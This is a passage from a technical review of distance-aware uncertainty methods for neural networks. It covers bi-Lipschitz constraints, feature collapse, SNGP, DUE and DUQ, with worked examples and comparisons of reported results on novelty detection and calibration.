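| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | about 530,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | about 2,200 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

With α = 0.5, a novel input is guaranteed to rank above a familiar one only if it is more than 530,000 times as far from the training data. With α = 0.9, two inputs one unit apart could have features that differ by as little as 10⁻¹². Computers often store features as 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, so rounding could make the two sets of features identical.

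These are worst cases. A network reaches the smallest factor only if every block cancels as much as it can of the difference between the same two inputs. A trained network probably preserves the distances between most pairs of inputs far better, but the bound gives no reason to expect this.

A small α gives a meaningful bound, but it leaves each block close to the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. Liu and colleagues warn that this restricts what the network can learn, and they tune c on validation data. If those data contain only familiar kinds of input, accuracy on them can show that c is too strict, but not whether it prevents collapse.

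### The cost of a strict bound

Invertible residual networks, introduced in 2019, meet the conditions exactly. No layer reduces the number of dimensions, and each block computes y = x + g(x), where the branch g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. One can recover x from y by starting with a guess for x and repeatedly replacing it with y − g(x), which converges because g shrinks distances. According to van Amersfoort and colleagues, such networks can guarantee the bi-Lipschitz condition, but they use considerably more memory and can be difficult to train.

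An invertible network doesn't necessarily preserve distances. The function f(x) = x³ is invertible, but it maps 0 and 0.01 to points only a millionth apart. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) cites earlier work which found that common invertible networks can become impossible to invert numerically because small errors grow so much during inversion.

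Strict blocks also rule out some simple functions. With one input variable, x + g(x) always has a slope of at least 1 − α, so each block preserves the order of its inputs. A chain of blocks does too, so it cannot represent y = −x.

Enforcing the bound strictly can lower accuracy on images. Wang and colleagues modified SNGP by keeping c below 1 and removing batch normalization. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.7% with c = 0.95 and 62.7% with c = 0.35, while Liu and colleagues had reported 95.7% for the ordinary version. The two papers trained their networks separately, and removing batch normalization probably lowered accuracy in itself, so the bound may not account for the whole gap.

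### Why a smaller feature space forces collisions

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that the networks people use in practice do not meet the conditions of the residual-block result. Researchers usually set c between 3 and 6. If α is 3, the lower factor 1 − α is negative, so the lower bound holds even if the block maps two different inputs to the same point.

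Image networks also reduce the number of dimensions. The residual network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used turns a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers into 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no map from n dimensions to fewer than n is bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights.

A bi-Lipschitz map cannot have fewer features than input coordinates, because it is continuous and never gives two inputs the same features. With two input coordinates and one feature, for example, the feature changes continuously around a circle in the input plane and returns to its starting value, so it must take the same value at two different points on the circle. For higher dimensions, the proof uses a 1911 theorem by Brouwer, which implies that if a continuous map from n-dimensional space into itself never sends two inputs to the same point, its image contains a small ball around each of its points. If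 there are fewer than n features, zeros can be added to bring the total to n, but the image then lies in a flat slice of the space, which contains no such ball, so the map must give two inputs the same features.

The proof does not identify the colliding inputs, so Smith and colleagues also describe a way to construct them:

1. At an input x, compute the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate at which each feature changes with each input coordinate. With n coordinates and m features, at least n − m independent directions have a rate of zero. They form the Jacobian's null space, which has at least 2,432 dimensions in the CIFAR-10 example.
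2. Take a step of length ε in one of these directions. The features change by an amount proportional to ε², because only the curvature of the map has any effect.
3. Recompute the Jacobian and repeat, choosing steps that do not cancel one another.

After N steps, the input has moved a distance proportional to Nε, while the features have changed by at most an amount proportional to Nε². If Nε stays at 10, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the bound on the feature change by a factor of ten. Smaller steps can therefore bring the features arbitrarily close together without bringing the inputs closer. In the two-class example, the null direction of the extractor that keeps only x₁ is always x₂, so the steps lead straight from (0, 0) to (0, 4).

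Computing the full null space takes too much computation for large networks. The practical version starts with a slight change to an image, then repeatedly picks a random direction and removes the part of that direction that would alter the distance to the original features.

The impossibility result assumes that inputs can vary in every direction. Real images occupy a much smaller part of pixel space, and a map can preserve distances within a lower-dimensional surface. For example, *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) unrolls a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet curled in three dimensions, with its structure almost intact. This suggests that a network could preserve distances between familiar inputs, but novel inputs may lie off the surface. A network could preserve every distance along the sheet and still map a point beside the sheet to the same features as a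 point on it.

### Do coarse differences survive?

Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for the good results of spectrally normalized networks. They propose that residual blocks preserve coarse (low-frequency) differences between images, and that these differences also survive the later reduction in size. Smooth shading is low-frequency, whereas fine stripes are high-frequency.

The reduction comes from downsampling. A convolution with a stride of 2 is the same as an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second row and column. If a row of pixels alternates between 1 and −1, keeping every second pixel gives 1, 1, 1, the same as a uniform row. A gradual change across the row would remain visible. Each such layer halves the highest frequency the features can represent, so two of them leave only the lowest quarter of the original range.

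The next step is to show that residual blocks do not erase these low frequencies first. If the branch g shrinks the low-frequency part of every difference, then, as before, its output is too small to cancel that part completely, so the block preserves some of it. A convolution scales each frequency separately, so one with a spectral norm below 1 shrinks them all. A ReLU is harder to analyze because it sets some pixels to zero, which mixes frequencies and can turn a fine difference into a coarse one. Smith and colleagues therefore assume that low frequencies dominate the difference between the two images, so that the low band has more content than any other band of equal width. They argue that mixing then cannot increase the low-frequency part.

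A row of four pixels shows that this condition is too weak. Take x = (6, 6, −2, −2) and y = (0, 0, −1, −1), and suppose that only the average, the lowest frequency, survives downsampling. The difference between x and y is (6, 6, −1, −1). Its four frequency components have magnitudes of 10, 9.9, 0 and 9.9, so the lowest one dominates. Now let g(x) = −(5/6) ReLU(x), which multiplies distances by at most 5/6. After the block, the difference is (1, 1, −1, −1). Its average is zero, so the coarse difference has vanished, although the theorem implies that a positive fraction of it must remain. The proof fails because it equates the magnitude of a sum of components with the sum of their magnitudes, which ignores cancellation.

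The extension to a whole network requires the further assumption that low frequencies dominate the difference at every intermediate layer too. Smith and colleagues say they have not proved this and doubt that anyone could without changing the architecture.

The evidence for the theory therefore comes from their experiments, which tested its conclusion directly. They trained wide residual networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured how often each branch shrank the low-frequency distance between images. With c below 1, the branches always shrank this distance in these tests, on all three datasets. The dominance condition held much less often, for 66% to 86% of the original images, depending on the dataset, and for under 20% in some layers. The networks therefore preserve coarse differences between natural images in more cases than the attempted proof suggests.

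However, it is unclear how much spectral normalization contributes. On MNIST, with c at 3 or more or without normalization, the first branch shrank the low-frequency distance in only 55% to 69% of cases. On CIFAR-10, it did so in every case at every setting, including without normalization. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect normalization to help on CIFAR-10, and on average these networks detected novel images best without it.

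A deliberate search also found pairs that break the pattern. On CIFAR-10, Smith and colleagues moved images by about 4.5 units and recorded how far the features moved:

| Spectral normalization | Any change to the image | Low-frequency changes only |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| c = 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Strict normalization made the changes somewhat harder to hide, although the raw distances also depend on the overall scale of each network's features. But low-frequency changes, which should survive according to the theory, were the easiest to hide. When Smith and colleagues added filters after every block to remove high frequencies, the search could no longer hide low-frequency changes, but accuracy fell greatly.

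Preserving coarse differences between inputs would not help a network detect novel inputs that differ from familiar ones mainly in fine texture. Whether it should preserve these fine differences is a separate question.

### Newer architectures

Networks with a guaranteed upper bound on how much they can increase distances have advanced considerably, mainly because they can certify that a small change to an input will not alter a prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a network that never increases distances to between 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. Such a bound does not prevent collapse, since a network that maps every image to the same point also satisfies it.

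Two designs from 2024 control both the lower and upper bounds on how much a network changes distances. Wang and colleagues' BiLipNet uses layers of the form μx + H(x), where μ sets the lower bound. Spectral normalization limits each weight matrix separately, but BiLipNet calculates all of a layer's weights together from unconstrained parameters, so that the layer satisfies both bounds whatever values those parameters take during training. BiLipNet also places orthogonal layers between these, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance and so let the network represent functions such as y = −x without distortion.

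Under the same theoretical bounds, BiLipNet was much more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the strict version of SNGP, at 86.2% against 76.7% with c = 0.95 and 84.5% against 62.7% with c = 0.35. So much of the accuracy that SNGP lost under strict bounds came from how it enforced them. Wang and colleagues also tested both networks with novel points on the two moons dataset. With c = 0.1, BiLipNet completely separated these points from the training data, but SNGP did not. Their main image tests measured accuracy and calibration, which do not show whether the network can detect novel images.

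*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) explains why layer-by-layer bounds are loose. Multiplying the bounds assumes that each layer stretches most in the same direction as the layer before it. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, each has a spectral norm of 1, but together they shrink all distances to a tenth.

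Their own network, BLNN, sets both bounds for the whole map with two numbers, α and β:

1. Build a network F(y) whose output is a convex (bowl-shaped) function with a curvature of at least 1/β.
2. For each input x, find the vector y that maximizes ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y), where ⟨y, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A more sharply curved bowl makes this y respond less to x, so it changes at most β times as fast as x.
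3. Output y + αx. The added term raises the lower bound to α and the upper bound to α + β.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested how tight the bounds are by fitting a function with a sudden jump. A good fit should use the steepest slope allowed at the jump. With a slope limit of 50, BLNN reached 99.9% of the limit, compared with 32.5% for spectral normalization and 6.8% for BiLipNet. BiLipNet's bounds are not always loose, since it reached 98% when the limit was 5.

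This control takes a lot of computation because each forward pass has to solve an optimization problem. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi estimate that one iteration takes roughly ten times the computation of an ordinary network, which is more than an ensemble of five networks would need. The basic version can also represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes simple rotations. A variant that constrains only some of the variables eases both problems, but it does not guarantee anything about distances along the others.

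In a small test, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with BLNN and trained on Fashion-MNIST. The AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 for detecting handwritten digits, and from 0.900 to 0.964 for detecting images of letters from the notMNIST dataset. But they set α to 0 and β to 3, so the guaranteed lower bound was zero and the improvement cannot be due to a guarantee against collapse.

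## How does a Gaussian process output layer turn distance into uncertainty?

A Gaussian process output layer gives each input a variance that rises as the input's features get farther from those of the training data. An ordinary output layer doesn't compute such a variance, even when the feature extractor preserves distances.

### A single training point

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the function's values at any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. A kernel sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. With the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, this covariance falls with the distance d between the inputs' features:

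k(d) = a exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

The amplitude a is the variance of the function's value before any data arrive, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls.

Take a = 1, ℓ = 1 and one training point with a label of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The rules for conditioning a normal distribution then give, at distance d from that point:

mean = exp(−d²/2) / 1.1

variance = 1 − exp(−d²) / 1.1

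| Feature distance | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the mean returns to zero and the variance returns to its starting value of 1. If the function is a logit, both changes move the prediction towards uniform probabilities, which is the minimax choice for inputs outside the training domain. The variance depends on the location of the data but not on the labels. It also levels off, so it cannot be used to rank an input at distance 10 against one at distance 100.

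This layer cannot repair feature collapse, as the second row shows. If a novel input is very different from the training point but the feature extractor maps it to within 0.1 of the training feature, the input's variance is 0.10, almost the same as the training point's 0.09.

Adding more data at the same place has little effect on the variance elsewhere. With n identical training inputs, the 1.1 in the formulas becomes 1 + 0.1/n. A million copies reduce the variance at distance 0 from 0.09 to almost nothing, but the variance at distance 2 only from 0.983 to 0.982. Some approximations of a Gaussian process lack this property.

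### How SNGP approximates the process

An exact Gaussian process with N training points requires the inversion of an N × N matrix, which takes a number of operations proportional to N³. Classification adds another difficulty, because the posterior (the distribution over functions after seeing the data) no longer has a closed form. SNGP, short for Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process, combines spectral normalization with an output layer that approximates both calculations. Liu and colleagues build the layer as follows, here with a length-scale of 1:

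1. Draw D random vectors w₁ to w_D with standard normal entries, and D offsets b₁ to b_D between 0 and 2π. Turn the feature vector h into D new numbers, φⱼ(h) = √(2a/D) cos(wⱼ·h + bⱼ). These are random Fourier features, and training never changes the wⱼ or bⱼ.
2. Compute each class's logit as φ(h)·β, where the weights β have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ. Train β and the feature extractor together by ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy plus ‖β‖²/2τ.
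3. Approximate the posterior of β by a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. This is the Laplace approximation, which takes the inverse covariance from the curvature of the loss. For two classes, with pᵢ the predicted probability for training example i, Σ⁻¹ = I/τ + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ.
4. For a new input, calculate the variance v = φᵀΣφ.
5. Divide the logits by √(1 + πv/8), then apply the softmax. This is the mean-field correction.

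The first step works because the product 2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) averages to cos(w·(h − h′)) over the offset b, and this cosine averages to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), the RBF kernel, over w. The inner product φ(h)·φ(h′) therefore estimates the kernel from D random draws. For distant features the true kernel is close to 0, but with D = 1,024 and an amplitude of 1 the estimate is typically off by about 0.03, and this error does not shrink with distance.

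In the third step, the paper calls τ the prior variance but writes τI in the formula for Σ⁻¹. If τ is a variance, the inverse covariance must contain I/τ instead, and the two versions agree only when τ = 1. The sum takes little computation, because the program adds up the contributions batch by batch during the final training epoch and then inverts one D × D matrix. In principle, the feature extractor should stay fixed during that epoch, but Liu and colleagues found that letting it change made no significant difference. Each prediction then needs roughly D² extra multiplications, about a million, and no second pass through the network.

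The logits of this layer are bounded because cosines never exceed 1. Moving an input outward along a straight ray therefore can't push the confidence ever closer to 1, whereas it does in the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues analyzed. However, the bound depends on β and may still allow high confidence.

In classification, each training example has a weight of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so examples the network classifies confidently do little to lower the variance. An example with a predicted probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of only 0.0099. The single training point in the earlier example had a noise variance of 0.1, which corresponds to a weight of 10, so it takes about 1,000 examples classified with 99% confidence to lower the variance as much. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly will therefore barely lower the variance around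 that data, which reduces the contrast between familiar and novel inputs.

With many classes, a separate matrix for each class takes too much memory. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use one shared matrix with weights p*(1 − p*), where p* is the highest class probability. The result is a lower bound on the classes' separate covariances, not an upper bound as they describe it, because the most probable class always has the largest weight and a larger weight means less variance.

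### From variance to confidence

How much the variance lowers confidence depends heavily on the amplitude. If a two-class model has a logit of 4, its confidence before the correction is 98.2%. With an amplitude of 1, the correction lowers this to 98.1% beside the training point (v = 0.09) and 96.8% at distance 2 (v = 0.98), so a confidence threshold would hardly separate the two points. With a variance of 100, the confidence falls to 65%. In a full Gaussian process the logit would also shrink towards zero, but random features only approximate this.

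Since SNGP divides all the logits by the same number, the correction never changes the predicted class. Liu and colleagues point out that the corrected confidence combines distance to the decision boundary with distance to the training data. Low confidence can therefore mean that an input is ambiguous or that it is novel. To tell which, one can look at the variance separately.

Softmax confidence ignores the overall level of the logits, which in this layer tends to decrease with distance from the training data. Liu and colleagues tried a score that depends on this level, K / (K + Σₖ exp(logitₖ)) for K classes. They report an AUROC of 0.984 with this score for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, compared with 0.960 for SNGP's softmax confidence.

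The average of a softmax over a normal distribution has no closed form, so the mean-field correction approximates it. The alternative is to draw random logits from that distribution and average the resulting probabilities. This needs no further pass through the feature extractor, but *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) estimates that 1,000 samples add about 7% to the running time of a ResNet-50, and a larger percentage to that of a smaller model.

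They propose replacing the softmax. Their version applies a sigmoid to each logit separately and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The average of a single sigmoid has an accurate approximation:

average of sigmoid(logit) ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where m is the logit's mean and v its variance. Take three classes with mean logits of 4, −4 and −4. With no variance, the first class gets a probability of 96%. With a variance of 100 for each logit it gets 48%, and as the variance grows further all three approach one third.

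The same approach fails for the ordinary softmax, which exponentiates each logit before dividing by the total. The average of exp(logit) is exp(m + v/2). If all the classes have the same variance, as in SNGP's shared-matrix version, the factor exp(v/2) cancels and the variance has no effect on the prediction.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested the idea on SNGP and two other methods. One of them, the last-layer Laplace approximation, keeps an ordinary output layer and estimates a normal distribution over its weights. On ImageNet, the closed formula with sigmoids gave this method a calibration error of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 random samples, and did not reduce accuracy. Part of the advantage over softmax models comes from the new training loss, which improved the networks even without a distribution over logits. The effect on novelty detection was small. For telling ordinary ImageNet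 photographs from slightly corrupted ones, the best score had an AUROC of 0.639, and sampling from the same model gave 0.632.

### Settings that need tuning

| Setting | Effect | Values used by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm bound c | Limits how far each layer can stretch distances | 0.95 for text, 6 for photographs, 10 for DNA sequences |
| Kernel amplitude | Sets how far the variance lowers confidence | 0.001 for DNA, 0.1 for text, 1 for ImageNet, 7.5 for CIFAR-100, 20 for CIFAR-10 |
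| Length-scale | Sets the feature distance at which variance rises | 2 |
| Number of random features D | Controls the error in the kernel | 1,024, or 2,048 for text |
| Ridge and discount factors | Control an optional moving average of Σ⁻¹ | 0.001 and 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues recommend searching over only the first two and leaving the rest at their defaults. They suspect that the length-scale matters little because the feature extractor can adapt to it during training. Doubling all the feature distances has the same effect as halving the length-scale.

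The amplitude is harder to set. Its best value varied by a factor of 20,000 between tasks, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 20 to 7.5 with stronger data augmentation. Liu and colleagues choose it by minimizing the log loss on held-out data, because a large network overfits its training data, which makes estimates from that data unreliable. If the held-out data are all familiar, though, this procedure only determines how much to reduce confidence on familiar inputs, and doesn't test whether the amplitude suits inputs far from the data. Liu and colleagues found that the amplitude had little effect on novelty detection by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The amplitude can still affect which inputs are deferred under a fixed threshold, because that depends on the size of the scores.

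### Which part of SNGP helps?

On the two moons dataset, only the combination of spectral normalization and a Gaussian process layer gave low confidence away from the data. The results differed in larger tests. The table shows the AUROC for detecting novel inputs using softmax confidence, averaged over ten training runs.

| Familiar and novel data | Ordinary network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process layer only | SNGP |
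|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Known bacteria, unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On photographs, nearly all the improvement comes from the output layer. Also adding spectral normalization changes the AUROC by at most 0.011, which is less than the standard deviation between runs for that pair of datasets. Smith and colleagues likewise found that normalization contributed little on CIFAR-10. A bound of 6 is also far too loose for the guarantee on residual blocks to apply.

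Normalization did help on the bacteria task, which is to identify species from DNA sequences. But that network has one convolutional layer and no residual connections. Without residual connections, spectral normalization limits how much the network can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them, so it probably didn't help by preventing collapse. It may have reduced overfitting instead, since normalization alone also raised accuracy on known bacteria from 84.4% to 85.6%.

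The output layer improved calibration much more than novelty detection. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error fell from 0.107 for the ordinary network to 0.034 with a Gaussian process layer. Some of this improvement probably comes from tuning the amplitude, which Liu and colleagues note works much like temperature scaling. They did not apply temperature scaling to the ordinary network.

### Deep kernel learning rewards collapse

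SNGP trains its feature extractor with cross-entropy and works out the variance at the end. Deep kernel learning, an older approach, trains the feature extractor and the Gaussian process together, on the process's own objective. This objective is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all the functions that the process allows. For regression with kernel matrix K, noise variance s and labels y, its logarithm is

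−½ log |K + sI| − ½ yᵀ(K + sI)⁻¹y − constant

The first term contains a determinant, which is large when the process allows many different patterns of labels, so this term penalizes complexity. The second term measures how well the process fits the labels. An ordinary Gaussian process has fixed inputs, but in deep kernel learning the feature extractor can also reduce the complexity penalty by moving the inputs' features.

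For example, with two training points, an amplitude of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant of the covariance matrix is 1.21 − k², where k is the kernel value between the points. The determinant is about 1.21 if their features are far apart and 0.21 if their features coincide.

| Features of the two points | Determinant term | Fit term, labels 1 and 1 | Fit term, labels 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
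| Far apart | −0.10 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Identical | 0.78 | −0.48 | −10 |

If the labels agree, moving the points together improves both terms. If the noise is also learnable and falls towards zero, the determinant for two identical points approaches zero and the objective grows without limit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prove this for exact regression, building on a result that the fit term always equals −N/2 at the optimum. They conclude that the objective can then improve only through the determinant, and that the determinant drives feature collapse.

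The labels still matter in this setting. Merging two points with different labels forces up the learned amplitude, and with it the complexity penalty, so the objective favors collapse within a class much more than between classes. The objective includes only training points, so it does not directly move novel inputs onto familiar ones. It can do so indirectly, because a feature extractor that merges different members of a class has to discard whatever distinguishes them, and a novel input may differ from the class only in those respects.

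SV-DKL, a deep kernel method from 2016, improved its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.498 to 0.959 when van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced VGG-19 with a constrained wide residual network, changing both the architecture and the constraint. With the same change, another deep kernel method, GPDNN, rose only from 0.876 to 0.958. VGG-19 alone therefore doesn't explain SV-DKL's failure, since GPDNN did far better with it. An ordinary softmax classifier on an unconstrained wide residual network reached 0.932, which suggests that the architecture could account for much of the rise. To settle this, we would need results for a deep kernel method on a wide residual network without spectral normalization, which van Amersfoort and colleagues did not report. Liu and colleagues' comparison does not settle it either, because SNGP's training loss contains no determinant.

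### DUE and inducing points

DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, is a version of GPDNN with the spectral norm bounded at 3. GPDNN reduces the features to 25 dimensions before the Gaussian process, which makes collisions more likely, whereas DUE uses all 640.

DUE reduces the Gaussian process's dominant computation from order N³ to order m²N by summarizing the N training examples with m inducing points. These are artificial points in feature space, each with an uncertain function value, that replace the real data in the kernel calculations. Training starts by clustering the features of 1,000 random examples and putting an inducing point at the centre of each cluster. It then adjusts the points, the kernel settings and the feature extractor together to maximize a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

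Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10. Using 1,000 improved neither accuracy nor log-likelihood, probably because a trained classifier's features cluster by class and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. An epoch of training took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary softmax network.

In van Amersfoort and colleagues' tests, DUE separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.958, and SNGP with 0.940. Liu and colleagues, using different scores and settings, report 0.960 for SNGP on the same task. The gap between the two SNGP results is larger than DUE's lead over SNGP. DUE and SNGP both had a calibration error of 0.018. On this evidence, neither approximation is better on CIFAR-10.

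### What happens with a million training points?

van Amersfoort and colleagues' main objection to SNGP concerns large datasets. They fitted both methods to a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data and a gap between about −3 and 3. With 1,000 training points, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap. With a million points from the same two clusters, its uncertainty in the gap was indistinguishable from its uncertainty at the data, although the gap was still empty. DUE's uncertainty there was similar in both cases.

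SNGP's variance can shrink even far from the training data because of its random features. Its output layer is a linear model with D unknown weights for each class. If D were 1, the function would be a single cosine wave of known frequency and offset, with only its height unknown. Enough data in one place would determine the height, and therefore the function's value everywhere. With a thousand cosines, it takes more data, varied enough to tell the cosines apart, but the function is still eventually determined everywhere. DUE keeps the RBF kernel itself, so its variance returns to its starting value far from every inducing point.

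In SNGP's defense, Liu and colleagues wanted a simple layer that responds to distance, not an exact Gaussian process. On a similar regression problem, their random-feature layer followed the exact process closely, apart from some ripples. The inducing-point method they compared it with kept its variance, but its mean did not return to zero in the gap and depended on where the inducing points were. They add that newer versions of that method may fix this.

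The shrinkage is also slower in classification. In regression every training point has full weight, but a million examples classified with 99% confidence have a combined weight of only 9,900. The objection is therefore weaker for a well-fitted classifier than the regression plot suggests.

For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, Liu and colleagues replace the sum over the training set with a moving average. After each batch, they keep 99.9% of the old Σ⁻¹ and add 0.1% of that batch's contribution. The result settles near the contribution of one average batch, however many batches there are, although they describe it as converging to the full sum. The variance in empty regions therefore does not shrink as the dataset grows.

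This answers the objection, but the variance near the training data also no longer falls as more data arrive, as epistemic uncertainty should. The initial ridge term, which represents the prior, fades by 0.1% with each batch. The resulting variance can still rank inputs by novelty, but it is no longer the posterior variance of any fixed model. DUE avoids this compromise, although Liu and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet.

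### Is the last layer enough?

SNGP and DUE calculate uncertainty only for the output layer and treat the feature extractor as exactly known. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) asked what this leaves out.

They approximate a trained network by a function that is linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

Here θ̂ are the trained weights and J(x) contains the rate at which the output changes with each weight. A normal prior on θ turns the linearized network into a Gaussian process with the kernel J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. J(x) can include all the weights or only those of the last layer, in which case it is the feature vector h(x) and the kernel is the inner product h(x)·h(x′).

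This last-layer kernel differs from the one in SNGP and DUE because it is an inner product, which does not measure distance. Suppose there is one training point, with a feature vector of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. A novel input whose feature vector is zero is one unit away, but its variance under the inner-product kernel is 0, lower than the training point's 0.09. The RBF kernel gives the novel input a variance of 0.67. Wilson and colleagues' results therefore help show whether uncertainty in the earlier layers matters, but they provide little evidence about which output layer is best.

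Their theory compares the two kernels by how probable each makes the training labels. It covers randomly initialized networks whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data. With suitable settings, both kernels reach the best possible value when the network's width is much larger than the number of training examples. The last-layer kernel does worse only when the training examples greatly outnumber the features, which is common in practice. For example, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, and ImageNet has about 625 times as many training examples.

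Wilson and colleagues argue that this disadvantage comes from random initialization. When they trained small networks and repeated the comparison, the last-layer kernel did better. The theory is also limited because it assumes the labels are random noise unrelated to the inputs. A model with few adjustable weights cannot fit many random labels, but it may still fit labels that the features predict well.

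The experiments provide stronger evidence. For each method, Wilson and colleagues started the chosen weights at several random points near their trained values, refitted the linearized model from each start, and measured how much the predictions varied.

- On nine regression datasets, the last-layer version had the better average log-likelihood on seven, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.
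- On four image tasks, including ImageNet with photographs of unfamiliar plants as the novel data, neither version was consistently better at error detection or novelty detection.
- On film reviews classified by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the AUROC for error detection was 0.842 with all the weights and 0.823 with the last layer. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.015 and 0.025. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71.

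For ordinary use, including the earlier layers adds a lot of computation and no reliable benefit. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because linearization covers only small changes around one trained network, so the versions with and without the earlier layers start from the same features. Deep ensembles, whose members learn different features, performed best in the study's image tests wherever they were computationally feasible.

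*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez et al., 2026), which Wilson and colleagues cite, claims that last-layer methods miss uncertainty from earlier layers. It proposes replacing the features with a compressed version of the full J(x).

When features collapse, a last-layer method can give two inputs the same variance while a method that also treats earlier weights as uncertain gives them different variances. In the two-class example, the feature is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with trained weights a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, and the log odds are −4 times the feature. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 4) both have the feature 0, so any last-layer method gives them the same variance. But the derivative of the log odds with respect to a₂ is −4x₂, which is 0 for the first input and −16 for the second. A method that includes a₂ among its uncertain weights therefore gives (0, 4) a higher variance,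 even though the trained feature does not depend on x₂.

In a deep network, this can work only if the features of novel and familiar inputs still differ in the layers before the collapse. Wilson and colleagues' tests do not isolate such cases. A direct test would use novel inputs whose final features overlap with those of familiar inputs, such as the dogs that Li and colleagues showed to a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

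## Can class centres or feature densities do the job more simply?

Distance to a class centre, or the density of training features around an input, can replace the Gaussian process output layer. Some of these scores work on an already trained network, and Mukhoti and colleagues found that a simple density detected novel images better than SNGP. Neither these scores nor the Gaussian process layer can undo feature collapse.

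### One centre per class

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced DUQ, the method with the gradient penalty. It replaces the softmax layer with a comparison between an input's features and a centre, or centroid, for each class:

1. Multiply the features h(x) by a matrix W_c that belongs to class c. This lets each class ignore different features.
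2. Compare the result with the centroid e_c, a vector of n numbers, using the kernel K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²).
3. Predict the class with the largest kernel value. The uncertainty, as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes it, is 1 minus that value.

The kernel is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. With σ = 0.1, the setting for CIFAR-10, the kernel is 0.37 when the average squared difference per coordinate is 0.02, and 0.007 when that difference is 0.1.

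The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It adds −log K_c for the correct class and −log(1 − K_c) for every other class. Unlike softmax probabilities, the kernel values don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be close to 0 for an input that fits no class.

Gradient descent trains the feature extractor and the matrices, but not the centroids. Each centroid is a moving average of the transformed features of its class, and keeps 99% to 99.9% of its old value at each batch. These slow updates help to prevent the instability that centroids had in earlier networks of this kind. The centroids can still drift, because the loss keeps falling as the classes move further apart. A penalty on the size of the network's weights stops the drift.

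On Fashion-MNIST, with handwritten digits as the novel images, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for a softmax network of the same design. Most of the improvement came from the output layer, since DUQ reached 0.948 without the gradient penalty. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the novel images, DUQ without the penalty did worse than softmax (0.861 compared with 0.906), but with the penalty it did better (0.927). van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that pulling the varied photographs of a class towards one point encourages collapse. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, also attributes the risk to the output layer's role in shaping the features during training.

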